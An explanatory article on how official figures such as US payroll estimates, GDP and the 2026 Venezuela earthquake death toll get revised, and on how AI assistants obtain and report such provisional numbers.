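# How AI assistants should report figures that are still being revised

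## What a provisional figure is, and how an assistant comes by one

A provisional figure is a published number that its producer expects to change. The producer is the body that compiles the number, such as a statistics office, a health ministry or an election authority. Death tolls after a disaster, monthly estimates of jobs, quarterly estimates of economic growth and vote counts on election night all start as provisional figures, because people need them before anyone can finish counting. The producer replaces the early number with later ones over the following hours, months or years.

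James Tebrake of the International Monetary Fund, in *A framework for recording and communicating revisions* (2019), described this arrangement as an implicit social contract in which statisticians supply timely numbers on the condition that users accept later changes. People who read a statistics office's own release can usually see that a figure may change, because the release carries a date and often a note about revisions, but if they ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini, they may see only the number.

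### One figure, three releases

Suppose a country's statistics office counts the new homes finished in July 2026. Local building offices send it lists, and in August it adds up the ones it has and publishes a total. Lists that arrive late raise the total in September, and in October the office discovers that one city sent part of its list twice.

| Release time | New homes finished in July 2026 | Revision since the previous release |
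|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2026 | 4,000 | none (first release) |
| 15 September 2026 | 4,300 | +300 |
| 15 October 2026 | 4,150 | −150 |

The reference period is the time the figure describes, which is July 2026 in every row. The release time is the date on which the office published a given version, and each version is a vintage. A late draft of chapter 21 of the 2025 System of National Accounts, the UN manual for compiling figures such as gross domestic product (GDP), defines a vintage as a value for one reference period released for use at a particular time. The earliest official vintage, 4,000, is the first release. The figure's scope is what it counts and what it leaves out. Here it counts newly built homes and leaves out flats converted from an old warehouse.

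A revision is a later vintage minus an earlier one for the same reference period. *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (2026) writes $A_t$ for the first official estimate for period $t$ and $B_t$ for the estimate in some specified later publication, so that the revision is $D_t = B_t - A_t$. The word "specified" matters. For the July homes, $D_t$ is 300 if the later publication is September's and 150 if it is October's, and the 150 conceals the fact that the total went up by 300 and then came halfway back. The same paper adds a forecast $m_s$, made at some date $s$ before the first release, with an error $E_t = A_t - m_s$. The later figure is then the sum of three parts:

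$$B_t = m_s + E_t + D_t$$

If a bank had forecast 3,900 homes, the October figure would be that forecast plus 100 for the bank's error and 150 for the office's revision. A news article can easily include the forecast, the first release and a later revised figure within a few lines of each other, all labelled "the July figure".

Some revisions come years later. *ALFRED*, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's archive of past versions of economic data, gives a small example. On 2 February 1990, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported an unemployment rate of 5.3 percent for January 1990, and on 8 March 1996 the rate for that month was revised to 5.4 percent.

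Labels are a poor guide to where a figure stands in this sequence. According to the UN draft, countries call their vintages "provisional", "first", "preliminary", "second" and "final", with no common standard. People often use "final" for what the draft calls a benchmark estimate, which draws on the fullest and best sources and which the producer doesn't expect to revise, but a new definition or data source can still change it. An official provisional estimate is sounder than its label suggests, because in the draft's terms it already follows the approved concepts and methods and lacks only complete data. An "experimental" estimate, by contrast, departs from the standard in some respect.

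Two correct figures can also mislead when their vintages differ. Tebrake imagines two countries that both report growth of 2.5 percent for 2018. Country A has just revised its figure up from 2.0. Country B hasn't revised its figure yet, and six months later lowers it to 2.0. Anyone who compared the two before that revision, without checking how old each figure was, would have concluded that the economies were growing at the same pace.

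### Four reasons why a number changes

The July total changed in September because more reports arrived, and in October because the office corrected an error. It could change again without any new reports if the office changes its method or its definition. For example, the office may have been counting zero finished homes for building offices that never reply, and could start estimating their numbers from earlier years. Or it could widen the definition to include warehouse conversions.

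Producers draw these distinctions slightly differently. The *Revision policy* of Statbel, the Belgian statistics office, separates planned revisions of provisional figures, revisions due to methodological changes, and corrections of errors, and it treats a change of definition as methodological. Tebrake lists six types: "statistical" revisions for new source data, "compilation" revisions for errors, "methodological" revisions, "conceptual" revisions for changes in coverage, and one type each for accounting rules and presentation. For somebody who quotes a single number, it seems best to separate changes of definition from changes of method, because a new definition changes what the number measures.

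A single revision can have several causes. In Tebrake's worked example, a country first puts its GDP at $100 billion and later at $110 billion. Of the $10 billion difference, $5 billion comes from a wider definition of GDP, $1 billion from an accounting rule, $2 billion from a better method of estimating rents, and only $2 billion from new survey data. Someone who compared the $110 billion with an earlier year's figure on the old definition would find growth that never took place. Statbel also warns that methodological changes often break a time series, so that numbers from before and after the change can't be compared.

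The four causes of revision also differ in how predictable they are. The UN draft gives the example of a country that publishes its GDP for the first quarter of 2023 on 30 May 2023. The figure may change that June as more data come in, in September 2025 when the statistics office aligns it with fuller annual accounts, in May 2026 after an economic census, and in September 2030 when new international standards take effect. A user could note all four dates in advance, but corrections of errors cannot be planned, as Statbel states.

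### What waiting does not fix

Figures change for reasons other than late reports, so waiting does not always resolve doubt about them. The economist Charles Manski divides the uncertainty in official statistics into three kinds, and waiting helps with only one. Significance's *How to communicate the uncertainty in economic statistics* describes all three in plain language.

Transitory uncertainty exists because collecting data takes time. It may be large at first, and it shrinks as data accumulate. The lists still missing on 14 August are one source of it, and it accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in a half-finished vote count on election night.

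Permanent uncertainty comes from gaps or errors in the data that are never corrected. Some people decline to answer a survey or answer it wrongly. In the invented country, some builders never register the homes they finish, so those homes will still be missing from the office's lists in ten years. Similarly, a casualty count will always miss deaths that no one ever records.

Conceptual uncertainty is uncertainty about what the figure means, and collecting more lists of finished homes won't resolve it. A home could count as finished when the roof is on, when an inspector signs for it, or when a family moves in. Even after the office chooses a definition, a user who wants to know whether the housing shortage is easing gets a number that leaves out demolitions.

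A figure that has stopped moving may therefore still be wrong. This is easy to miss because people usually judge a provisional figure by how much earlier ones moved. Tebrake describes an experienced user who sees first-quarter growth of 0.5 percent, knows that such estimates normally shift by 0.1 of a point in either direction over the year, and expects a final rate between 0.4 and 0.6. That range is a sensible prediction of what the office will publish later, but not of the economy's true growth, because past revisions don't reflect firms that never report at all. A better method might reduce the gap those firms leave, but someone has to decide to adopt one.

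### Three routes to a number

An assistant can come by a figure in three ways, and each brings different information about time.

The first way an assistant comes by a provisional figure is from memory. An assistant runs on a language model, a program that developers train to predict a very large body of text. Traces of the facts in that text remain in the model's parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The text ends at the training cutoff. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model as encoding facts as they stood at that date, and says that a fact has drifted when the true answer now differs from the true answer then. A model with a cutoff of 1 September 2026 could have learned that builders finished 4,000 homes in July, but not that the figure was later revised to 4,300.

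A model does not have a single cutoff date. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested models against successive versions of the same documents and found that the effective cutoff varies by source and often differs drastically from the one the developer reports. A model's newspapers may be months more recent than its statistical tables. Newer text also doesn't simply overwrite older text. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases, such as who holds a given office, in which a model gives the outdated answer even though the newer one can be recovered from it. Putting a date before the question produced the newer answer in 61 to 81 percent of those cases.

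A date would probably help less with a provisional figure than with the name of an officeholder. An office has one holder after another, so the year identifies the right person. But "in July 2026" fits all three vintages of the housing total, and only the release time distinguishes them.

An assistant working from memory also can't reliably tell what the current date is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana, when asked for the main events of December 2024, treated that month as still in the future, even though its documented knowledge ran to June 2025. Nor does anything in memory mark a number as withdrawn. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) cites a test by Thelwall and colleagues in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles thirty times each, and none of the 6,510 assessments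 mentioned a retraction. The OECD says only that the same may hold for superseded data series, but the mechanism looks similar, because in both cases the notice of withdrawal is separate from the thing withdrawn.

The second route is retrieval, in which the assistant looks up pages or data before it answers. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes ChatGPT searching the web and returning answers with source links. Retrieval can find figures released after the training cutoff, and the pages are often dated. But a page's date is when the page was published, which may not be when the figure in it was released. A magazine feature from late October can quote the August total, and an accurate article from 14 August can't include the fact that a newer figure came out in September.

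An assistant can also get figures wrong when it has the right document. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, tested general-purpose assistants on official statistics for the IMF and found that they frequently gave plausible but incorrect figures. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) reports that the testers asked ChatGPT for the G7 economies' growth rates from 2018 to 2025, as given in the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. It was right 34 percent of the time when they repeated the request within one conversation, 17 percent when they opened a new conversation each time, and 14 percent when they loaded the publication itself. The last test had only five prompts, so the drop from 17 to 14 percent means little, but it is more striking that loading the publication brought no improvement.

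The third route is a licensed live feed. A company arranges for a news agency or a producer to supply current values in machine-readable form, and the assistant passes them on. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has shown vote counts from the Associated Press (AP) for elections in the United States and Brazil once the polls close. Google's *Working with The Associated Press to provide fresh results for the Gemini app* announced a feed of real-time AP information for Gemini. StatGPT, the IMF's own system, uses a related method that doesn't depend on a news agency. The language model only translates the user's question into a query, and the statistical agency's database returns the published figure.

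Of the three routes, a feed can carry the best information about time, if its designers include it. The St. Louis Fed's data service attaches a "real-time period" to each value, giving the dates between which that value stood. The St. Louis Fed explains that a request returns the data available today unless it names a past date, in which case it returns what people knew then. A request for the January 1990 figure as of the day it was first released should return 5.3 percent. Few figures come with information this complete, and a feed only keeps an assistant's figures from being out of date. A provisional number is still provisional when copied exactly, and OpenAI notes that election officials, not the AP, remain the authority on certified results.

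### Why one short answer is hard

The simplest policy would be to give only the latest number, and there is a fair case for it. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED versus ALFRED* page says that most people want the most accurate information available today about the past, and aren't interested in what people knew on an earlier date. Someone making a decision on 20 August needs a figure more than a paragraph on the theory of revisions.

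People may still rely on an assistant's answer after the figure in it has been revised. Someone might copy the sentence "Builders finished 4,000 new homes in July" into a report in August, when it is a fair summary. By the time a colleague reads the report in November, the office's own count contradicts the sentence. A database can replace its old value overnight, but nobody goes back to fix the report.

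An assistant could instead write, "The statistics office's first count, published on 14 August, put new homes finished in July at 4,000, and the office will update it in September." This contains an as-of statement, which tells the reader when the reported version was current. The sentence is about a publication as well as homes, so the October revision does not make it false. It is about twenty words longer, and it only partly protects someone reading in November, who has to notice that the count is old and look for a newer one. It also doesn't cover the unregistered homes or the warehouse flats, which need their own warnings. A two-sentence answer has room for the number, its date and perhaps one such warning, and the most important warning will probably differ between a vote count and a death toll.

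## How economic estimates are revised

On 4 December 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its first estimate of November's change in employment, a loss of 6,000 jobs. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The BLS also lowered its estimates that day for September, from a gain of 60,000 jobs to 3,000, and for October, from 165,000 to 144,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000* (2026).

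November's figure was a first estimate, October's a second and September's a third. All three will probably change again in February 2027, when the BLS checks its survey against a much fuller count.

### From employers' replies to a monthly estimate

Every month the BLS surveys about 121,000 businesses and government agencies, with some 631,000 worksites, on how many people were on their payrolls during the pay period that includes the 12th. The survey covers every industry except farming. Decker (2026) explains in *Measuring Payroll Employment* how the replies become a national figure.

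The BLS calculates how fast combined employment grew at the worksites that answered both this month and last month, then applies that rate to last month's total. Suppose those worksites had 40 million employees in October and 40.02 million in November. Their employment grew 0.05 percent, which on a national total of 158 million comes to 79,000 new jobs. The BLS does this separately for each narrow industry.

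This method misses firms that have just opened or closed. A new firm can't enter the sample until at least a year after it hires its first employee. A missing reply doesn't show that a firm has shut down, because many healthy firms don't reply either. The BLS therefore assumes that worksites that didn't reply grew at the same rate as those that did, which amounts to assuming that new firms roughly replace closed ones. It then uses what it calls the birth-death model to forecast the net job creation this leaves out, and adds that forecast to its estimate. Decker calculates that the model's forecasts made up more than 70 percent of the private-sector job gains in the monthly releases for 2025.

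The last step is seasonal adjustment, which removes changes that recur every year, such as shops letting staff go after Christmas. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) table of successive estimates, the first figure for January 2026 is a loss of 2,649,000 jobs before adjustment and a gain of 130,000 after it. The BLS re-estimates the seasonal factors every month, so an adjusted figure can change even if no employer sends in new data.

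Employers usually do send in new data after the first estimate. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) slides, the BLS had on average 68.3 percent of the replies it expected by the first estimate in 2020–2023, 89.0 percent by the second and 92.8 percent by the third. The Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) puts the more recent share at the first estimate just above 55 percent. These percentages leave out employers who refuse to take part or who stopped replying months ago, so even the third estimate uses replies from less than 92.8 percent of the intended sample.

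### The yearly benchmark

After the third estimate, the figure normally does not change until the benchmark revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) needs this revision because each month's total builds on the previous month's, so small errors add up over the year. Nearly all employers must report their employees to state unemployment-insurance offices. These records cover about 97 percent of the jobs in the survey's scope, according to the BLS's *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025), and the BLS fills in the rest from other sources, such as railroad pension records. It then replaces the survey's estimate for March with the combined count. The difference between the two is the benchmark revision.

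The BLS has to connect the new March level to the previous year's. It assumes the error built up at a steady rate, so it adds eleven-twelfths of the March difference to February, ten-twelfths to January, and so on back to one-twelfth for the previous April. The unadjusted revision for March 2024 was −598,000, which lowered the level for April 2023 by about 50,000, for September 2023 by 299,000 and for February 2024 by 548,000.

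In effect, the BLS subtracted about 50,000 from job growth in every month of that year, without finding out which months had been wrong. If the survey had overstated July and understated August, the error would remain after the benchmark, and Decker points out that such monthly fluctuations largely stay in the data forever. For the nine months after March, the BLS applies the survey's growth rates to the new level and reruns the birth-death model.

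One benchmark release can contain several correct figures that are easy to confuse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 11 February, revised the adjusted employment level for March 2025 down by 898,000. It also revised job growth over the calendar year 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, a cut of 403,000. The first revision corrects the estimated number of jobs at one date and the second corrects the estimated number added over twelve months, so neither means that anyone was laid off.

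The insurance records aren't necessarily correct. In the large benchmark revisions of 2009, 2010 and 2012, errors in the birth-death model explained on average 82 percent of the total revision. Decker finds that they explained only 14 percent of the 2025 revision. The rest came mainly from employers who didn't answer the survey, or who gave the survey one number and the insurance office another. In *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*, Berger (2026) considers these conflicting reports the main problem in that revision and says that nobody knows for sure which number is right.

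Baker (2026), in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*, suggests that employers may have counted undocumented immigrants in the survey but left them out of their insurance filings, which could explain the downward revision. The larger-than-average downward revision for hotels and restaurants is consistent with this, though Baker says a serious test would need more detailed industry data. If the explanation is right, the benchmark removed some real jobs from the count.

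### Comparing benchmarks on the same basis

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announces a preliminary benchmark revision to its job figures in August or September and the final one the following February. It leaves its official series unchanged until the final revision. On 28 August 2026, the BLS estimated the revision for March 2026 at −79,000 jobs, or −0.1 percent (*Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary*, 2026). The job figures published since then, including those of 4 December, don't include this revision.

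| Benchmark month | Preliminary, unadjusted | Final, unadjusted | Final, seasonally adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | −306,000 | −187,000 | −266,000 |
| March 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 | −589,000 |
| March 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 | −898,000 |
| March 2026 | −79,000 | due February 2027 | due February 2027 |

The March 2025 revision has two final values because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) makes two changes at once. It compares the survey with the insurance records before seasonal adjustment, which gives −862,000. It also re-estimates five years of seasonal factors, which lowers the adjusted level for March by another 36,000 and gives −898,000. The BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) also gives a third value, an error of −861,000 after allowing for a reconstruction of the data on banks.

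Which value to use depends on the comparison. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Technical Note* (2026) explains that the agency calculates its preliminary benchmarks from data that are not seasonally adjusted. The preliminary figure of −911,000 should therefore be compared with the unadjusted final figure of −862,000, which shows that it was 49,000 too low. Comparing it with the seasonally adjusted figure of −898,000 would wrongly suggest a difference of only 13,000.

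Even careful writers can get these figures wrong. Neis (2026), in *National Employment Benchmark*, compares the preliminary revision of −306,000 for 2023 with a final −266,000, a gap of 40,000, but the gap is 119,000 when both figures are unadjusted. Baker lists an adjusted revision of −898,000 for 2025 alongside an unadjusted −598,000 for 2024, and gives the 2022 revision as a gain of 56,000, where the BLS table has 506,000. An assistant that retrieved either article would find a wrong comparison, clearly stated.

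Berger thought a small upward revision was the most likely outcome in August 2026. By the day before the release, nine of the twelve months of insurance records were public, and they showed more job growth than the survey did. Berger said the revision might be slightly negative, but that another large cut would be a surprise. The revision was slightly negative, so the forecast was wrong about the sign but about right on the size.

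The total also conceals larger changes underneath it. The preliminary revision was −178,000 for private employers and, by subtraction, +99,000 for government.

The final figure for March 2026 could still be positive. Berger notes that the preliminary estimate has usually been too pessimistic, because states tend to revise their insurance records upward. In the three earlier rows of the table, the final unadjusted figure was higher than the preliminary one by 119,000, 220,000 and 49,000. An upward revision as large as either of the first two would turn −79,000 into a gain, though three cases are a very small sample.

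### GDP has more sources and larger revisions

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) normally publishes three estimates of a quarter's GDP, roughly one, two and three months after the quarter ends. It revises the figure again in yearly updates, and every few years in a comprehensive update that can also change definitions and methods.

GDP is harder to estimate than employment because it combines many sources, including the payroll survey, and some of them are benchmarked only after a long delay. By February 2026, the BLS had aligned its payroll figures with insurance records up to March 2025, but the monthly surveys of retailers and manufacturers that feed into GDP had incorporated fuller annual data only up to 2022.

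Decker compares annual revisions to the level of GDP and to private payrolls, using data since 2004. The average revision, ignoring direction, was 0.7 percent for GDP and 0.3 percent for private payrolls. Decker adds that the comparison is a little unfair because GDP is a much more complicated statistic.

GDP revisions have sometimes been large enough to change conclusions about the economy. *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* gives two examples. In 2011 the BEA raised its estimate of the 2007–2009 contraction from 4.1 to 5.1 percent, and in 2014 it revised its first-quarter estimate from an expansion to a contraction.

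### Average revisions, with and without the sign

Two averages summarise how a series has behaved in the past. Write $D_t$ for the revision to the figure for month $t$, as before, and $n$ for the number of months. The mean revision is

$$\text{MR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_t$$

and the mean absolute revision, which ignores plus and minus signs, is

$$\text{MAR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |D_t|$$

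For 2024, the BLS table lists these revisions from the first to the third estimate of monthly job growth, in thousands: −97, −39, 7, −67, −56, −88, 30, −64, 1, 31, 34 and 67. The mean revision is −241/12, or about −20, and the mean absolute revision is 581/12, or about 48.

A typical first estimate that year was therefore off by 48,000 jobs, and the first estimates were too high by 20,000 on average. The mean revision shows whether first estimates tend to be too high or too low, and the mean absolute revision shows how large the errors are. A series with a mean revision of zero could still be unreliable if large upward and downward revisions cancelled out.

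For every month from January to August 2025, the third estimate was lower than the first, by 67,000 on average. Because every revision was downward, the average is the same size whether or not the direction of each revision is counted.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether revisions have become worse. Decker finds that revisions between the first and third estimates of private payrolls averaged 0.065 percent of employment in 2020–2025, more than double the 0.028 percent of 2015–2019. The Cleveland Fed tested benchmark revisions since 1980 for a lasting change in their pattern and found none. Both can be right, because they study different revisions and the late 2010s were an unusually calm period to compare with. Decker's average for the recession years of 2007–2009 is also 0.065 percent.

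### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the BLS cut its estimate of May's job growth from 144,000 to 19,000 and June's from 147,000 to 14,000, a total of 258,000 jobs. President Trump then fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her of manipulating the data. He gave no evidence, according to SJV Sun's *Employment growth through March revised downward*. William Beach, whom Trump had chosen for the same post in his first term, called the firing groundless and said that the commissioner doesn't see the numbers until the staff have finished them.

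In slides on an earlier release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) attributes the change in the unadjusted figures to additional replies and the rest of the revision to seasonal adjustment. The same subtraction, applied to the BLS's published tables, attributes 182,000 of the 258,000 jobs to additional replies (28,000 in May and 154,000 in June) and the other 76,000 to new seasonal factors. Additional replies and new seasonal factors are ordinary parts of every monthly release.

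The BLS also published large downward revisions under President Biden. In August 2024, less than three months before a presidential election, it announced a preliminary benchmark revision of −818,000 jobs. The mean monthly revision was negative in both 2023 and 2024.

If the BLS had invented the cuts to May and June, the survey should have ended up well below the fuller job count from insurance records. Instead, the preliminary benchmark for March 2026 showed that the survey was 79,000 jobs too high after a year that included both months. A yearly total can't confirm the figure for any one month, but this one doesn't support the idea that the cuts were fake.

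### News or noise

If revisions tend to go in one direction, correcting for this in advance may or may not work, depending on why the figures change. In the 1980s the economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro set out a way to test this by asking whether revisions are "news" or "noise".

Revisions are news if the producer has already made the best use of everything it knew at the time. The later figure $B_t$ then differs from the first release $A_t$ only because of facts that nobody had yet, so nothing known on release day helps to predict the revision. Revisions are noise if the first release is the later figure plus a measurement error:

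$$A_t = B_t + e_t$$

where the error $e_t$ is unrelated to $B_t$. The revision then removes the error, so $D_t = -e_t$. An unusually high first release probably contains a positive error, and should on average come down.

The test is to fit a line through past revisions:

$$D_t = \alpha + \beta A_t + u_t$$

where $u_t$ is whatever the line doesn't explain. If revisions are news, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ should be zero. If they are noise, $\beta$ should be negative. There is a companion test with $B_t$ in place of $A_t$ on the right, where noise implies a slope of zero. The spread of the figures is another clue, since under news the later figures vary more than the first releases, and under noise they vary less.

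Suppose a statistics office measures jobs in thousands, its past revisions give $\alpha = 20$ and $\beta = -0.2$, and its new first release is 300. The predicted revision is 20 − 0.2 × 300 = −40, so the best guess for the later figure is 260. If the test had indicated that the revisions were news, the best guess would have stayed at 300.

Mankiw and Shapiro concluded in 1986 that revisions to US output were mostly news. But a revision can be part news and part noise, and Jacobs and van Norden published a more general model in 2011 that allows for this. Their model also doesn't require any published vintage to equal the true value, as Ahmed notes in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026). This matters for a figure like the benchmarked payroll total, which has errors of its own.

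US payroll revisions seem to be partly predictable. The Cleveland Fed tested each benchmark release from 2010 to 2025 and found that past benchmark revisions help to predict the figures in the next release. The link has weakened in recent years, when the most recent twelve months of revisions passed only a looser statistical test, though older revisions still passed a strict one.

A statistical link of this kind is not enough to correct new estimates. In 2021, third estimates of monthly job growth were higher than first estimates by 159,000 on average. In 2022 the mean revision was −6,000, so adding 159,000 to each first estimate would have overshot the third estimates by 165,000 on average. An assistant that adjusted official figures based on recent revisions could easily make them less accurate.

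### From past revisions to a range

It is safer to use past revisions to show how far a new figure might move. The simplest method is to add the spread of past revisions to the new figure. The Cleveland Fed reports that between 1980 and 2025, the middle half of revisions from the first estimate of monthly job growth to the latest one lay between −58,000 and +67,000. Adding these limits to the first estimate for November 2026, −6,000, gives a range from −64,000 to +61,000.

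So the job loss in the headline could easily be revised to a gain. The range covers only half of past revisions. It also gives revisions from 1985 and 2025 equal weight, although the workforce grew a great deal between those years.

*Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, from July 2026, develops a more refined method that starts before the first release, when only a forecast is available. The method adds each past error in such forecasts to the current forecast, which produces a set of possible first releases. For each of these, it predicts the revision from a line like the one in the news test, with a separate starting point for each calendar month. Together, the results form a distribution for the later figure. Once the first release is out, only the step that predicts the revision is needed.

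Splitting the problem makes it possible to use more history. For one US inflation measure, the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), the typical record held 258 past revisions, but only 49 had a matching forecast. A method that needed a forecast for every revision would discard most of them.

The paper tests this on four US inflation series for 2022–2025, predicting whether inflation would later turn out to have sped up or slowed down, and by how much. There were 134 outcomes, and the predicted ranges were meant to contain 90 percent of them. The basic version's ranges contained 118, or 88 percent. A version that gave more weight to recent forecast errors contained 124, the same number as an established statistical model, with ranges about a third narrower than that model's. Many of the outcomes overlap in time, so they amount to fewer than 134 independent tests.

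Confident predictions still failed sometimes. A forecast for June 2025 pointed to a clear slowdown in core PCE inflation, which excludes food and energy. The chance of a slowdown was 98.4 percent if forecast errors and revisions were unrelated, and 91.5 percent under the least favourable assumption about how they were related. The later release showed a slight acceleration.

The method also depends on revisions behaving as they did in the past. In a simulation where older records followed a different pattern from current ones, the share of outcomes inside the 90 percent range fell from 89 to 83 percent, even though the ranges widened. This would be a concern for payrolls, where the main source of benchmark error has shifted from the birth-death model to the survey itself.

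Ahmed, writing in September 2026, proposes building the same distinction into large forecasting models that developers train in advance on many kinds of data. The proposed model predicts two numbers for each period, the first published value and the value that stands a fixed time later, by default 180 days. It predicts them jointly, because the two tend to be high or low together. If $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_M$ are the uncertainties of the first and the later value and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the uncertainty of the revision is

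$$\sigma_D = \sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_M^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_F\,\sigma_M}$$

If two values each have an uncertainty of 100,000 jobs and their correlation is 0.9, the revision has an uncertainty of about 45,000 jobs. Treating the values as unrelated would give 141,000, more than three times as much.

Ahmed also warns that if a researcher downloads today's version of a series and asks such a model to "forecast" 2024, the inputs already contain corrections that nobody had in 2024. Using the vintages available at the time fixes the inputs, but a recently trained model may have learned the later values during training. So far Ahmed has run the system only on artificial data and has not tested whether it forecasts real revisions better than existing methods.

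## How casualty counts rise, fall and stay in dispute

The BLS knows months in advance when it will revise a jobs figure, and it has decades of past revisions to judge by. A government counting the dead after an earthquake has neither advantage. Its first figure includes only the bodies already found and reported, so it is nearly always far too low, and nobody knows how many remain.

### Two months of counting in Venezuela

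On the evening of 24 June 2026, earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck northern Venezuela 39 seconds apart. According to Michigan Public's *Death toll climbs to 164 killed, 971 injured in major earthquakes* (2026), the authorities counted 32 dead in the early hours of the next day. By about seven that morning, the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, had raised the toll to 164.

Later that day Jorge Rodríguez, the president of the National Assembly, put the death toll at 188, according to Michigan Public's *The death toll is rising after major Venezuelan earthquakes topple many buildings* (2026). Late in the evening the health minister, Carlos Alvarado, put it at about 235, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Neighbors dig through Venezuela rubble to search for loved ones* (2026). A few hours of rescue work could explain that gap. The gap in injuries is harder to explain, since Jorge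 Rodríguez reported 1,520 and Alvarado 4,300 or more. A day later, Associated Press' *Things to know about Venezuela's powerful earthquakes* (2026) put the number of injured at 3,360, so the officials were probably not all counting the same injuries.

Saltman, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *As Venezuelan morgues fill and the death toll slowly rises*, reported a week after the earthquakes that Venezuelans and outside observers thought the official count was remarkably low. The count kept growing as crews cleared rubble and forensic teams identified bodies, according to Maturana (2026), in *Venezuela’s twin earthquakes*. The work was slow, and AFP's *Venezuela unable to tally missing from cataclysmic quakes* (2026) describes a police officer watching a team lift his son's body from the ruins after a 40-day search.

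The count of injured people was 16,740 on 13 July, according to RSOE EDIS's *Death toll from Venezuela earthquakes rises to 4,561* (2026), and had not changed by 24 July. The last two tolls in the table below come from Jamaica Observer's *Venezuela earthquake death toll rises to 6,438* (2026) and CP24's *Venezuela quake death toll surpasses 6,500* (2026).

| Release time (2026) | Official deaths | Share of the 24 August toll | Reported by |
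|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June, early hours | 32 | 0.5% | Michigan Public |
| 25 June, about 7 a.m. | 164 | 2.5% | Michigan Public |
| 25 June, National Assembly president | 188 | 2.9% | Michigan Public |
| 25 June, health minister | about 235 | 3.6% | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 26 June | 920 | 14% | Associated Press |
| 1 July | 2,295 | 35% | Saltman and colleagues |
| 13 July | 4,561 | 70% | RSOE EDIS |
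| 24 July | 5,546 | 85% | Maturana |
| 3 August | 6,125 | 94% | AFP |
| 17 August | 6,438 | 99% | Jamaica Observer |
| 24 August | 6,509 | 100% | CP24 |

The Venezuelan toll available on the night of 25 June was less than four percent of the figure two months later. By comparison, even the BLS's large benchmark revision for March 2025 changed the number of US jobs by less than one percent.

The toll rose by about 190 a day in the first half of July and by about 10 a day in the week to 24 August. The slowdown could mean that the count was nearly complete or that fewer people were digging.

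### Later pages with older numbers

Reports with the same date can give different tolls. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) and the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, each issued one dated 30 June. PAHO's *Earthquakes in Venezuela (M7.2 and M7.5) Situation Report #3* (2026) reported 1,719 deaths, and OCHA (2026) reported 1,943. The source notes in the Spanish edition, PAHO's *Terremotos en Venezuela Reporte de Situación N.3* (2026), explain most of the difference, because they show that PAHO took its toll from the government's update of 29 June. Both organisations probably used the government's figures, one day apart.

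Gaps between death tolls are easy to misread. Espacio Público (2026), a Venezuelan organisation that campaigns for access to information, compared the official toll after one month, 5,546, with OCHA's 5,398, and presented the comparison as evidence that official sources lagged behind international ones. For deaths, however, the official figure was higher, and OCHA's was probably an earlier version of it.

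PAHO's *Earthquakes in Venezuela (M7.2 and M7.5) Situation Report #10* (2026), dated 3 September, gives 6,301 deaths and cites the government's report of 24 August. But the government's toll on 24 August was 6,509. PAHO's *Earthquakes in Venezuela (M7.2 and M7.5) Situation Report #9* (2026) had already given 6,301 deaths on 12 August, along with the same count of hospital patients, 73,356. It looks as if someone updated the source's date without updating the numbers. An assistant that relied on the most recent page from a reputable health body would therefore report a toll about three weeks old, with a footnote that made it look newer.

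### What the US Geological Survey estimated

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs an automatic system called PAGER that estimates deaths before anyone has counted them. It combines a map of how strongly the ground shook with a map of where people live. In simplified form, the expected number of deaths is

$$E = \sum_i P_i \, r(S_i)$$

where $P_i$ is the number of people who experienced shaking of intensity $S_i$, and $r(S_i)$ is the share of them who would die, judging by past earthquakes in the same country or similar ones. Suppose 2 million people felt moderate shaking that kills 1 in 10,000, and 200,000 felt severe shaking that kills 1 in 50. The estimate is 200 + 4,000 = 4,200 deaths. If severe shaking killed 1 in 25 instead, it would be 8,200. Small changes in the death rate for the worst-hit places matter a great deal, so PAGER publishes probabilities for brackets that each span a factor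 of ten.

USGS revises these estimates too. It issued the first version, *M 7.5, 16 km SW of Morón, Venezuela* (2026), 66 minutes after the earthquake. Version 7, *M 7.5, 28 km SE of Yumare, Venezuela* (2026), followed a day later, and version 13, *M 7.5, 20 km ESE of Yumare, Venezuela* (2026), after two and a half weeks. The titles differ because USGS kept relocating the epicentre, which may partly explain why the estimates changed. The percentages below are matched to PAGER's usual brackets.

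| Time after the earthquake | 100–1,000 deaths | 1,000–10,000 | 10,000–100,000 | Over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17% | 43% | 31% | 7% |
| 1 day | 5% | 27% | 44% | 24% |
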